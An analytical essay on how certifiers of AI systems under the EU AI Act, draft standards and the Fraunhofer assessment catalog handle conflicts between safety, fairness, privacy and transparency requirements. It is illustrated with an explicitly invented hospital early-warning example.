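# Trading off incommensurable requirements when certifying an AI system as acceptable

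## What a certifier decides, and what it means for requirements to lack a common scale

Conformity assessment means checking a product, service or organisation against stated requirements and issuing a statement of the result. Lifts, toys and medical devices go through it before sale in the European Union, and the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends it to AI systems classed as high-risk. A certifier has to judge an AI system against requirements of safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. These requirements can conflict. For example, a change that protects patients' records may make a hospital system miss more emergencies. There is no agreed scale for how much of one requirement is worth how much of another. Philosophers call this incommensurability, and decision analysts have built methods for making decisions despite it.

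### Who assesses, and with what result

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the ISO standard that sets the field's vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as any "need or expectation that is stated". A requirement can be detailed, such as a maximum error rate, or general, such as a demand that a system treat people fairly.

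The standard sorts assessors by their relation to the thing being assessed. The first party is whoever provides it. The second party, such as a buyer or a regulator acting for consumers, has a user's interest in it. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first party. An attestation that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration if the provider makes it and a certification if an independent body does. Both come after the decision, or conformity judgment, which is the conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated", so a refusal may mean only that the evidence was insufficient.

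Under the AI Act, the assessor depends on the kind of system, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains. For systems used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) checks its own work. For biometric systems, the provider may do this only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor appointed by a national authority, must examine the system. AI inside a product that already has its own safety law follows that law's procedure.

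Most hospital software falls under this last rule. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including clinical decision-support software, need a notified body. It gives 2 August 2028 as the date the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to them, based on what was then a political agreement. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

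The amended AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products, though the body can extend it after a re-assessment. A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. The body can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. Public authorities act mostly after a system is sold. A market surveillance authority that has reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and can order its correction or recall. The authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still unacceptable because it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, in which case it must make the operator remove the danger.

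A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, covers the organisation. As *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out, it does not establish that any particular system complies with the AI Act.

### Passing is different from being best

A conformity judgment is pass or fail, and it concerns one system at a time. Five versions of a system might all pass, or all fail, and a version that passes may be worse than one the provider did not submit. On this view, the provider makes the trade-offs when deciding which version to build and submit, and the certifier only checks whether that version meets the requirements.

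The picture is accurate wherever each requirement comes with a fixed number. It fails for general requirements, which, under ISO's definition of inspection, an inspector checks "on the basis of professional judgement". Suppose the requirement is that the remaining privacy risk be acceptable. An inspector can hardly judge this without asking how many more emergencies the system would have missed if the risk had been reduced further. That question compares the system with others the provider could have built, so deciding whether the risk is acceptable involves a choice between versions after all.

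A certifier might try to avoid these trade-offs by refusing any system in which two values conflict. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, rejects this proposal, arguing that we should then probably never use AI at all. That seems right if any shortfall in a value counts as a violation of it. The argument is less convincing against a scheme with modest thresholds, since a system can be imperfect on every value and still meet every threshold.

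### Four requirements and an invented example

A requirement is what someone demands, and a criterion is the standard an assessor uses to check whether it is met. Practical schemes put several steps between the two. According to *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), the Fraunhofer research organisation's AI Assessment Catalog breaks each dimension into risk objectives, then criteria, then measures, and ends with an overall assessment.

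The four requirements at issue here all appear, in slightly different words, among the seven principles for trustworthy AI in the EU AI Act's *Recital 27*. In plain terms:

- **Safety:** the system does not cause serious harm, and does not fail to prevent the harm it is there to prevent.
- **Fairness:** the system does not serve one group of people worse than another without good reason. The word has rival readings. Petersen separates direct discrimination, which involves hostility, stereotyping or neglect, from indirect discrimination, where neutral-looking inputs such as income or housing produce a skewed result.
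- **Privacy:** personal data serve only permitted uses, and outsiders cannot recover them from the finished system.
- **Transparency:** the people who rely on the system, or live with its results, can find out what it does and why.

These requirements sometimes conflict in practice. *SCITUS (2026)*, a framework that adapts American risk guidance to Canadian rules, describes a conflict between fairness and privacy. Testing for bias requires demographic data, but privacy laws restrict its collection. In the framework's immigration scenario, the remedy was to ask people to volunteer the data. Only 23% did, which allowed a partial analysis.

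The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital wants software that monitors patients' readings and alerts staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. The developer has five versions. A is the plain version, B has strong privacy protection, and C is a simple model that staff can read. For D, the developer gathered extra data on patient groups to correct bias. E is another candidate.

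| Version | Missed emergencies per 1,000 patients | Gap in miss rate between two patient groups (points) | Attacker's gain over chance (points) | Alerts whose reason clinicians state correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| B (strong privacy protection) | 7 | 8 | 1 | 45% |
| C (simple readable model) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 85% |
| D (extra group data) | 5 | 2 | 9 | 50% |
| E | 8 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

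Lower is better in the first three columns of figures, and higher is better in the last. The first column measures safety by the number of emergencies for which the software raised no alert, per 1,000 patients monitored. The second measures fairness by the gap between two groups of patients in the share of emergencies missed. If the software misses 10% of the emergencies in one group and 15% in the other, the gap is 5 percentage points.

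The privacy column measures how well an attacker who holds a patient's record can guess whether the developer used it to train the software. A coin toss would be right 50 times in 100. The attacker is right 56 times against version A, a gain of 6 points, and 51 times against version B, a gain of 1 point. To measure transparency, assessors show clinicians an alert, ask why the software raised it, and compare their answers with the true reason.

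### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who look at such a table often say that they "cannot compare" safety with privacy. They may mean that the two values share no unit, that nobody can rank the versions, or merely that people disagree about the ranking. The first claim can be true while the other two are false.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, identifies six ideas that philosophers have called incommensurability and recommends reserving the word for one of them. In that sense, two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has a unit, such as the degree on a thermometer. Without such a scale, nobody can say that one thing is 20 units more valuable than another, or three times as valuable.

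Two columns of the table are labelled "points", but the points measure different things. Moving from A to D narrows the gap between patient groups by 3 points and raises the attacker's gain by 3 points. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, but that doesn't mean the two changes cancel out. The first figure concerns how unequally the software misses emergencies, and the second concerns how often an attacker guesses right about a patient's record. Both measurements are sound, but neither measures how much the change is worth.

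Options can still be ranked when requirements lack a common scale. Suppose one flat costs £10 a month less than another but sits above a nightclub that closes at five in the morning, while the other is quiet. A tenant who gets up at six can see that the quiet flat is better without knowing the value of a night's sleep in pounds. The word "incommensurable" comes from a similar case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Greek mathematicians found no common unit for the side of a square and its diagonal, though the diagonal was plainly longer.

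The hospital's versions allow the same sort of judgment. C beats E in all four columns, so it is better, and no rate of exchange between the columns is needed to show this. Decision theorists call this dominance. A ranking can also be obvious without dominance. Suppose a sixth version matched A except that clinicians understood 46% of its alerts instead of 45%, and it missed forty emergencies per 1,000 patients instead of four. Nobody would hesitate to reject it, even though it is more transparent than A.

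Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, often by scoring each option on each criterion and weighting the criteria. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends it when quantitative and qualitative criteria are mixed and hard to compare directly, and illustrates it with the example of choosing an apartment to rent.

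The second claim, that nobody can rank the options, is stronger. It concerns options, such as versions A and C, rather than the values those options have to some degree, such as safety and privacy. Chang calls two options incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. One such relation may be parity, which Chang has proposed as a fourth alongside better, worse and equally good. Incomparable options cannot be placed on a common scale, but lacking a common scale does not make options incomparable. Usage varies a good deal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies "incommensurable" to the options themselves, but makes much the same point about values: apples and oranges differ in kind, and that alone does not settle whether a shopper can rank two baskets of them.

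Any such comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Two careers may be incomparable in the sense of purpose they give but easy to rank by financial security. A is clearly better than C at catching emergencies and clearly worse at making itself understood. The certifier is asking about a third respect, something like acceptability as a warning system on this hospital's wards.

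On that question A and C are hard to rank. Over 10,000 patients, C would miss 70 emergencies and A would miss 40. In exchange for the 30 additional misses, C has a slightly smaller gap between patient groups and halves the attacker's gain, and clinicians understand its alerts 85% of the time instead of 45%. An assessor might know all this, find neither version better, and still be unwilling to call them equally good. The second claim could therefore be true of A and C, though it could not be true of C and E.

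The third claim is about disagreement between people. A ward nurse may rank version A first, while the hospital's data protection officer ranks C first. Their disagreement does not prove that the versions have no ranking, since one of the two people may be wrong. They may also be answering different questions, the nurse about use at the bedside and the officer about the handling of records. Or they may mean different things by "fairness". Petersen calls this a conceptual conflict, and defining the term can often resolve it.

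Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking exists either. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. People can agree on everything that bears on the answer, including that each was ahead in some respects, and still find no obvious way in which either was more creative overall. Similarly, the members of a certification panel could agree in their assessments of A and C and still find neither better overall.

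## What law, standards and audit schemes say about conflicting requirements

The EU AI Act recognises that its requirements can conflict, and Article 9, on risk management, obliges providers to balance them. It gives no method for doing so, and therefore does not settle how a certifier should rank versions A and C. The standards bodies that were supposed to supply the detail have so far drafted a document that leaves the decision to the provider. The most definite rule for conflicts comes from a German research institute and is voluntary. Legislators have themselves settled part of one narrow conflict, over the use of sensitive data to test for bias.

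### What Article 9 requires

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and estimate the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life. EU law counts privacy and non-discrimination among fundamental rights, so Article 9 covers a leak of patient records, or a warning system that works worse for one group, as well as missed emergencies. Transparency is a separate requirement in the same part of the AI Act.

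Under paragraph 4, a provider choosing measures must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and achieve "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements". The hospital example shows why the Act needs this clause. Version B, with strong privacy protection, reduces the attacker's gain to 1 point, compared with 6 for version A, but it misses 7 emergencies per 1,000 patients, compared with 4 for A.

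On a strict reading, the paragraph requires the provider to balance the measures used to fulfil the requirements, rather than the requirements themselves. The provider must still fulfil every requirement and may only choose how. This would matter a great deal if the requirements were numerical, but most aren't. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider who decides how much accuracy to give up for privacy is also deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate, so the strict reading changes little in practice.

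Paragraph 5 requires residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard (each source of possible harm) and for the system overall. If an assessor finds the privacy risk of version D unacceptable, D fails despite its narrow gap between patient groups, because the privacy risk has to be acceptable on its own. A system can also fail on the overall test alone, if it has several risks that are each barely tolerable but together exceed what a hospital should accept.

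The same paragraph requires the provider to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". If this duty applied to each criterion separately, it would rule out every version in the example. A misses the fewest emergencies, B gives the attacker the least, C has the clearest alerts and D has the smallest gap between groups. Each of these four does worse on the other three criteria than another version shows to be feasible, and E does worse on all four. The legislators can hardly have meant to rule out all five. The duty makes sense only if the balance in paragraph 4 limits it, so that a provider need not reduce one risk if doing so would raise another too much. Article 9 contains no scale or set of weights for deciding when an increase is too large.

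The phrase "judged to be acceptable" also does not specify who judges. Since the provider has to run the risk management system, the provider judges first. A notified body then reviews that judgment for the hospital's software, but no outside body does so for most systems in education or employment. Jacobs and colleagues add that scholars have criticised even outside review, because the assessors are private bodies under contract to the providers they assess.

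Paragraph 8 does limit the provider's discretion in one way, by requiring it to test the system against metrics and thresholds that were defined beforehand and are appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act sets no figures, but a developer who has written down a limit for the attacker's gain cannot quietly raise it after seeing version D's 9 points.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The best-known British test for when a company may stop reducing a safety risk is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The English courts explained the test in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. A company may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A mine owner would have to fit roof supports that cost somewhat more than the injuries they prevent seem to be worth, but would not have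 to spend a large sum to remove a trivial danger.

Before the AI Act was finished, there was a dispute about whether it would allow this kind of reasoning. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the drafts then under negotiation. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". EU law on medical devices uses the same phrase, but defines it to mean as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. The AI proposal left out that definition, suggesting that its duty was stricter.

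The Commission had already taken a strict position in 2010, when it objected to the international risk management standard for medical devices. That standard had treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers take cost into account. The European edition then ruled out economic considerations. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, this caused confusion. The industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. In practice, "state of the art" seems to have meant current good practice in the industry, which gives no principled reason to stop reducing risk at that point.

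The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to be more open about such judgments. The final text took some of its wording and dropped the rest:

| Point | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
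| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |
| Role for outside experts and stakeholders in reducing risks | No | When relevant | No |

Paragraph 3 now limits the whole article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed that wording.

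The final text can be read as either allowing or excluding cost as a consideration. The case for allowing it rests on "reasonably" in paragraph 3, the "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 and the repeated demand for "appropriate" measures. But technical feasibility is a matter of engineering, not price, and the legislators had the phrase "reasonably judged" before them and did not adopt it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying this part of the Act, which may help. Until then, a provider who rejects a privacy measure purely because it is expensive is taking a legal risk.

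The position is different when a measure makes another requirement harder to meet. Fraser and Bello y Villarino distinguish the financial cost of a precaution from the loss of usefulness it causes. Their example of the latter, taken from guidance on the medical device standard, is an electrosurgical unit, which operates by electric current. Turning its power down below the effective level would reduce some risks but make it useless for surgery. The emergencies missed because of strong privacy protection are a loss of this kind. Paragraph 4 plainly allows a provider to take them into account, since it concerns how the requirements affect each other. The hospital's software is also a medical device, so the definition in the medical device rules, which refers to benefit and risk, applies to it as well.

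Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a compromise for AI, partly because it favours caution. The company must resolve doubts in favour of reducing the risk, and the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the burden must be before the company can refuse it. This works well when a risk is weighed against money, but it helps much less when a risk is weighed against another risk. A cautious assessor could resolve doubts in favour of patients' privacy and prefer B to A, or in favour of patients in danger and prefer A to B. To use ALARP here, someone would first have to decide which risk to reduce and which to treat as the burden of reducing it, and that decision largely settles the outcome.

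Fraser and Bello y Villarino are also concerned about who makes these decisions. They quote a Commission statement from 2000 that judging acceptable risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". Engineers at a software company have no political mandate, and the company gains financially if they resolve doubts in favour of less work. Standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to guide the judgments and affected groups to contribute to them. Article 9 as adopted does not require a provider to consult anyone.

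### The draft standard and the new dates

In EU product law, legislation sets general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. If the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A standard on AI risk management could therefore have supplied what Article 9 lacks.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, published the draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), in May 2026. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider then reduces the risks and evaluates whether what remains is acceptable, taking account of the state of the art.

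The draft's structure follows Article 9. It has one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. A later clause covers evaluating the overall risk. An annex deals with fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is difficult to apply to conflicting requirements. An assessor can say that a missed emergency is three times as likely as a leaked record, but has no common scale for the severity of different kinds of harm. This may not matter much for a single hazard, because the assessor can compare one leak with another. Overall residual risk is harder to judge because the assessor must consider leaks and missed emergencies together.

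The draft has good reason to leave the levels to providers, because it covers every kind of AI system, and a tolerable error rate for sorting job applications doesn't indicate what is tolerable on a hospital ward. But two developers could then submit nearly identical warning systems, set different limits for the attacker's gain, and both follow the standard correctly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino worried that legislators would cede public policy to standards bodies, but if the draft is adopted in its present form, much of the decision will pass to individual companies instead.

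The draft may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for it, lists 11 September to 11 November 2026 for public comment in Germany. The standard can't be finished until the committee has dealt with comments from the national bodies.

Slow progress on standards is one reason why the rules now apply later than planned. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, gives two new dates for the requirements on high-risk systems, including Article 9:

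- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The law firm Orrick, in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are, or form part of, products under existing safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers (the organisations that use it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If the developer sold version A to a private hospital in early 2028 and did not change the design afterwards, Article 9 would not apply to that version.

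The amendment adds another uncertainty for medical software. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 9. The developer of the hospital's software therefore does not yet know which parts of Article 9 it will have to satisfy, although the medical device rules on risk will apply either way.

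### The Fraunhofer rule for conflicts

The AI Assessment Catalog of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, first published in German in 2021, sets out a more definite procedure. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version. It is a guide for developers and assessors, without legal force, and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

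The assessor first rates the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, based on how much damage a failure could do. A low rating removes the dimension from the assessment, but reliability can never be rated low. The catalog gives decisions on the type of medical treatment as an example of a high rating for fairness, so the hospital's software would probably be rated high too.

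For each remaining dimension, the assessor or developer analyses the risks, sets objectives, and chooses criteria for checking whether the objectives are met. If a criterion is a number, they must define and justify a target range. Like the draft standard, the catalog prescribes no thresholds, because a figure suitable for one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwriting, where errors matter less if it suggests how to complete a word than if it checks signatures on contracts.

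The assessor then compares the results with the criteria. A missed target doesn't automatically mean failure. The assessor records it, and at the end of each dimension classifies the remaining risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Only after this does the assessor look across the dimensions, where the following rule applies:

| What the assessor finds in the dimensions rated medium or high | Result |
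|---|---|
| An unacceptable risk in at least one | The system must not pass as trustworthy |
| Only negligible risks | The system passes |
| Some non-negligible risks, without a plausible case that conflicts between dimensions make them unavoidable | The system should not pass |
| Some non-negligible risks, with a plausible case that conflicts make all of them hard to avoid, and a justified choice of priorities | The system may pass, and the assessor must explain the judgment in detail |

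Once the assessor has classified the risks, the rule determines the first three results. A system with an unacceptable risk fails however well it does elsewhere, which agrees with the hazard-by-hazard test in Article 9. The third row goes further than the Act's wording, because a system can fail over a risk that is acceptable in itself if the developer could have avoided that risk without making something else worse.

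Version E misses 8 emergencies per 1,000 patients. If the assessor classifies this and E's other risks as non-negligible but acceptable, E would pass a simple pass-or-fail check of each dimension. It should still fail under the Fraunhofer rule, because C dominates E and the developer therefore cannot blame E's shortfalls on a conflict between the criteria. But the assessor must know about C, or at least that something like it is possible, to see this. A developer who submits only E without disclosing C may get a weak system approved.

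The rule is less useful for A and C. The developer of A can argue that clinicians understand only 45% of its alerts because the simpler model that would raise this to 85% misses 3 more emergencies per 1,000 patients. The developer of C can make the same argument in reverse. If the assessor finds both arguments plausible and neither version has an unacceptable risk, both may pass. Poretschkin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a bank uses AI to assess whether customers can repay a loan. Even experts may be unable to interpret the models that give reliable results. Poretschkin and colleagues write that, after careful consideration, it may be possible to accept a decline in performance in return for an interpretable model, but they don't say how large a decline.

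When judging the developer's priorities, the assessor should take into account the need for protection, as rated in the first step. A small loss in a dimension rated medium is easier to justify if it prevents a loss in one rated high. But with only three ratings available, safety, fairness and data protection could all reasonably be rated high in a hospital, and the ratings would then not help the assessor choose between them.

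The assessor therefore has discretion mainly in deciding where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, whether the claim that a risk is unavoidable is plausible, and whether to pass a system that "may" pass. I don't consider this a defect of the catalog.

 It obliges people to state a judgment that they would otherwise make silently, and it tells a developer what kind of argument can succeed.

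The medical device approach differs in that the final decision depends on whether the device's benefits justify its overall risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that a system may remain too dangerous for its benefits even after its maker has done everything feasible. The Fraunhofer rule for conflicts does not mention benefits, but its first row guards against the same danger because an unavoidable risk can still be unacceptable. An assessor who wanted to weigh the emergencies the software catches against the risks it creates would have to do so earlier, when classifying each risk.

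Poretschkin and colleagues also address who decides. They want the organisation that uses or operates the system to have an authority that confirms the outcome and takes responsibility for the remaining risks, and they recommend considering the interests of all key stakeholders. This is more than Article 9 requires, though the authority would still be part of an organisation with an interest in the result.

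### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The conflict between bias testing and privacy law in the Canadian immigration scenario also arises in the EU, where data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and other "special categories". *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. EU legislators settled part of this conflict themselves rather than leaving all of it to providers and assessors.

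The original EU AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only as an exception and where strictly necessary. *Recital 70* justifies this on the ground that protecting people from discrimination is a matter of substantial public interest. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The Commission also wanted to relax the condition from strict necessity to necessity. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but restored the strict necessity condition.

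The European Union's amending regulation replaced the old rule with Article 4a. A provider may use special categories of data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must limit re-use, control and document access, and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). No other party may receive or access the data. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and must record why it needed them.

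The permission rests on public interest, so the provider avoids the weakness of the Canadian remedy, which relied on volunteers. Deployers may use the permission too, so the hospital could check the software on its own patients. The amending regulation justifies this by noting that deployers' actions can also cause bias. Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. The legislators intended the permission to apply before the high-risk requirements do, so that providers can prepare for them.

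Article 4a sets an order of steps but does not specify how much privacy a given reduction in bias is worth. The developer tries less intrusive data first and, if they are not good enough, may use sensitive data to address bias under strict safeguards. An assessor can check most of this without weighing fairness against privacy, by asking whether the developer tried synthetic data, who had access to the sensitive data, and whether they were deleted. The words "effectively" and "strictly necessary" still require some judgment. If synthetic data would reveal most of the bias but not all of it, somebody has to decide whether the rest matters enough to justify using sensitive data.

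Suppose the developer of version D met every condition in Article 4a when gathering the extra data on patient groups. Of the five versions, D has the smallest gap between the groups, at 2 points, but the largest attacker's gain, at 9 points. Deleting the data afterwards does not change the attacker's gain, because the attacker works from what the finished software has learned. An assessor might argue that the developer did not meet the conditions after all, because state-of-the-art privacy protection should have included a training method that leaks less. If no such method was available, Article 4a allowed the developer to collect and use the data, but the assessor must still decide under Article 9 whether the remaining privacy risk is acceptable.

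## Measuring each requirement and checking that the conflict is real

Version D has the narrowest gap between patient groups and the highest attacker's gain. Before deciding whether the first makes up for the second, an assessor should check that the conflict is real. The figures may be poor measures of fairness and privacy, or another design might do well on both. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found examples of both, and also conflicts that remained after researchers tried to remove them by changing the design.

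### How a requirement becomes a number

A requirement such as "fair" must be defined in measurable terms before software can be tested against it. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) describes how to do this. The people involved first ask which failures can occur, how often, and with what consequences. They then choose a measure for the particular use and agree on acceptable values. For example, "the system should be usable" becomes a time limit for a given task. If nobody can defend an exact figure early on, they can agree on a range, such as 80 to 89.9%.

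Each step can go wrong. The test conditions may differ from those where the system will be used. Maalej and colleagues describe how Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease lost accuracy in Thai hospitals, where about 20% of the images were of lower quality than its developers had assumed. Similarly, version A's figure of 4 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients depends on which wards the developer tested it in.

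The measure may also track the wrong thing. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, discusses a healthcare model that used patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their need for care. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending perfectly and still misjudge their needs more often than other patients'. The hospital could make the same mistake if it counted an emergency only when staff moved a patient to intensive care. If staff move one group's patients less readily, some of that group's emergencies go uncounted, and the gap between the groups looks smaller than it is.

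*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) calls such measures proxies and argues that the popular ones leave out much of what people care about. Researchers have defined fairness in more than 21 ways. The standard measure of privacy, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model, but does not address whether anyone should have collected the record. Many explanation tools approximate a complicated model with a simpler one near a single decision, so the explanation can differ from what the complicated model did. The hospital's transparency test avoids this last problem by comparing clinicians' answers with the true reason for the alert, though it doesn't measure what patients understand.

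Some requirements also have better measures than others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications against the EU's seven principles and found well-developed measures only for fairness. An assessor will often have a dozen fairness measures to choose from and perhaps one rough test of transparency. This difference reflects what researchers have worked on, and is no reason to give transparency less attention.

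### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Some fairness measures conflict mathematically. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) summarises the classic proofs. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three common fairness conditions cannot all hold at once unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people to whom the predicted event happens. Chouldechova proved a similar result that is easy to check by hand.

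Suppose a warning system monitors 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 20 patients deteriorate in the first group and 60 in the second. The developer has made the system equally good for both groups in two respects: it misses 10% of emergencies, and half of its alerts are correct. It therefore catches 18 emergencies in the first group and 54 in the second. Since half the alerts are wrong, it also raises 18 false alarms in the first group and 54 in the second. These fall on 980 stable patients in the first group and 940 in the second, so the false-alarm rates are 1.8% and 5.7%. The general relation is:

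False-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, c the share of alerts that are correct, and m the miss rate. If two groups have the same c and m but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ however well the system is engineered, unless it raises no false alarms or catches no emergencies.

The hospital's table includes only the gap in miss rates. Version D could have a 2-point gap in miss rates and a much wider gap in false alarm rates. On a ward, a missed emergency is usually worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to use the miss-rate gap as the criterion, but an assessor should still ask for the false-alarm gap.

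Other fairness measures do not suit a warning system. Demographic parity, for example, requires equally frequent alerts in both groups. Dai and Xiao cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 4 points here. To meet demographic parity, the system would have to ignore real emergencies in the second group or raise needless alerts in the first. An assessor can disregard a conflict between safety and demographic parity in this case, because fairness on the ward does not require equal alert rates.

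The proofs rule out exact equality, but most certifiers would not require it. In 2023, Bell and colleagues allowed small differences between groups. Dai and Xiao report that Bell and colleagues' tests on 18 datasets found many models that came close to satisfying the conflicting measures together. The smallest possible gap depends on the base rates, and an assessor who knows these can use the equation to calculate it.

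### Conflicting measures and conflicting values

Datta and colleagues conclude from such results that even when a formula for privacy and a formula for fairness exclude each other, it may still be possible to treat people fairly without exposing their records. They want developers to choose measures for each setting, for example by asking which flows of information are appropriate in a hospital. But one of their examples shows that a conflict between proxies for privacy and fairness can still harm people. When the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, the method reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average. Census figures guide federal funding, so a small community could lose money for a road or a school.

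Fazelpour examines the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. He begins with the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. This set usually contains many models, and they can differ greatly in fairness and interpretability. Requiring fairness or interpretability therefore noticeably reduces accuracy only if no model in the set meets the requirement.

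Even when making a model fairer lowers its measured accuracy, Fazelpour gives three reasons not to read this as a trade-off between values. The accuracy figure may measure the wrong outcome, as with medical spending. The model may be one part of a larger system in which people act on its output. Effects may also change over time. For example, a lender that approves more loans to a disadvantaged group for the sake of fairness may leave that group worse off if many borrowers default and damage their credit records.

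The second reason could change the comparison between versions A and C, because the safety column doesn't account for how staff respond to alerts. Suppose 40 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and A raises an alert for 36 of them and C for 33. Suppose also that staff act in time on 95% of C's alerts but only 80% of A's, because they often can't tell what prompted A's. They would then reach about 31 patients in time with C and 29 with A, so C would be the safer version. C is already ahead of A on the other three criteria, so it would dominate A and the conflict would disappear.

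Those percentages are guesses, and only a trial on the wards could replace them with measurements. The trial could have the opposite result, since Fazelpour notes that some explanations have made experts rely on AI more and check it less. Without such a trial, A stays in the comparison. But the example supports his main point, that measuring the model alone can show a conflict that doesn't exist in the hospital.

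Dai and Xiao see more value in inconsistent measures and want to keep them. They argue that each measure of fairness expresses what some group means by the word, so dropping one excludes that group's view. They add that a concept like fairness has no single defining property, and that several measures capture more of it than one does. Training a model on conflicting goals can also stop it from exploiting the quirks of a single measure. They recommend setting a tolerance range for each measure and recording whose values it represents.

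The first two arguments are good reasons for an assessor to look at more than one fairness figure. The third is about training, so it matters more to developers than to certifiers. None of the three justifies keeping a measure that fails Fazelpour's test of validity. Medical spending was a bad measure of need, and it would still have been bad with a better measure beside it. Dai and Xiao also accept that the benefit comes from the diversity of measures, and that inconsistency is a nearly unavoidable side effect.

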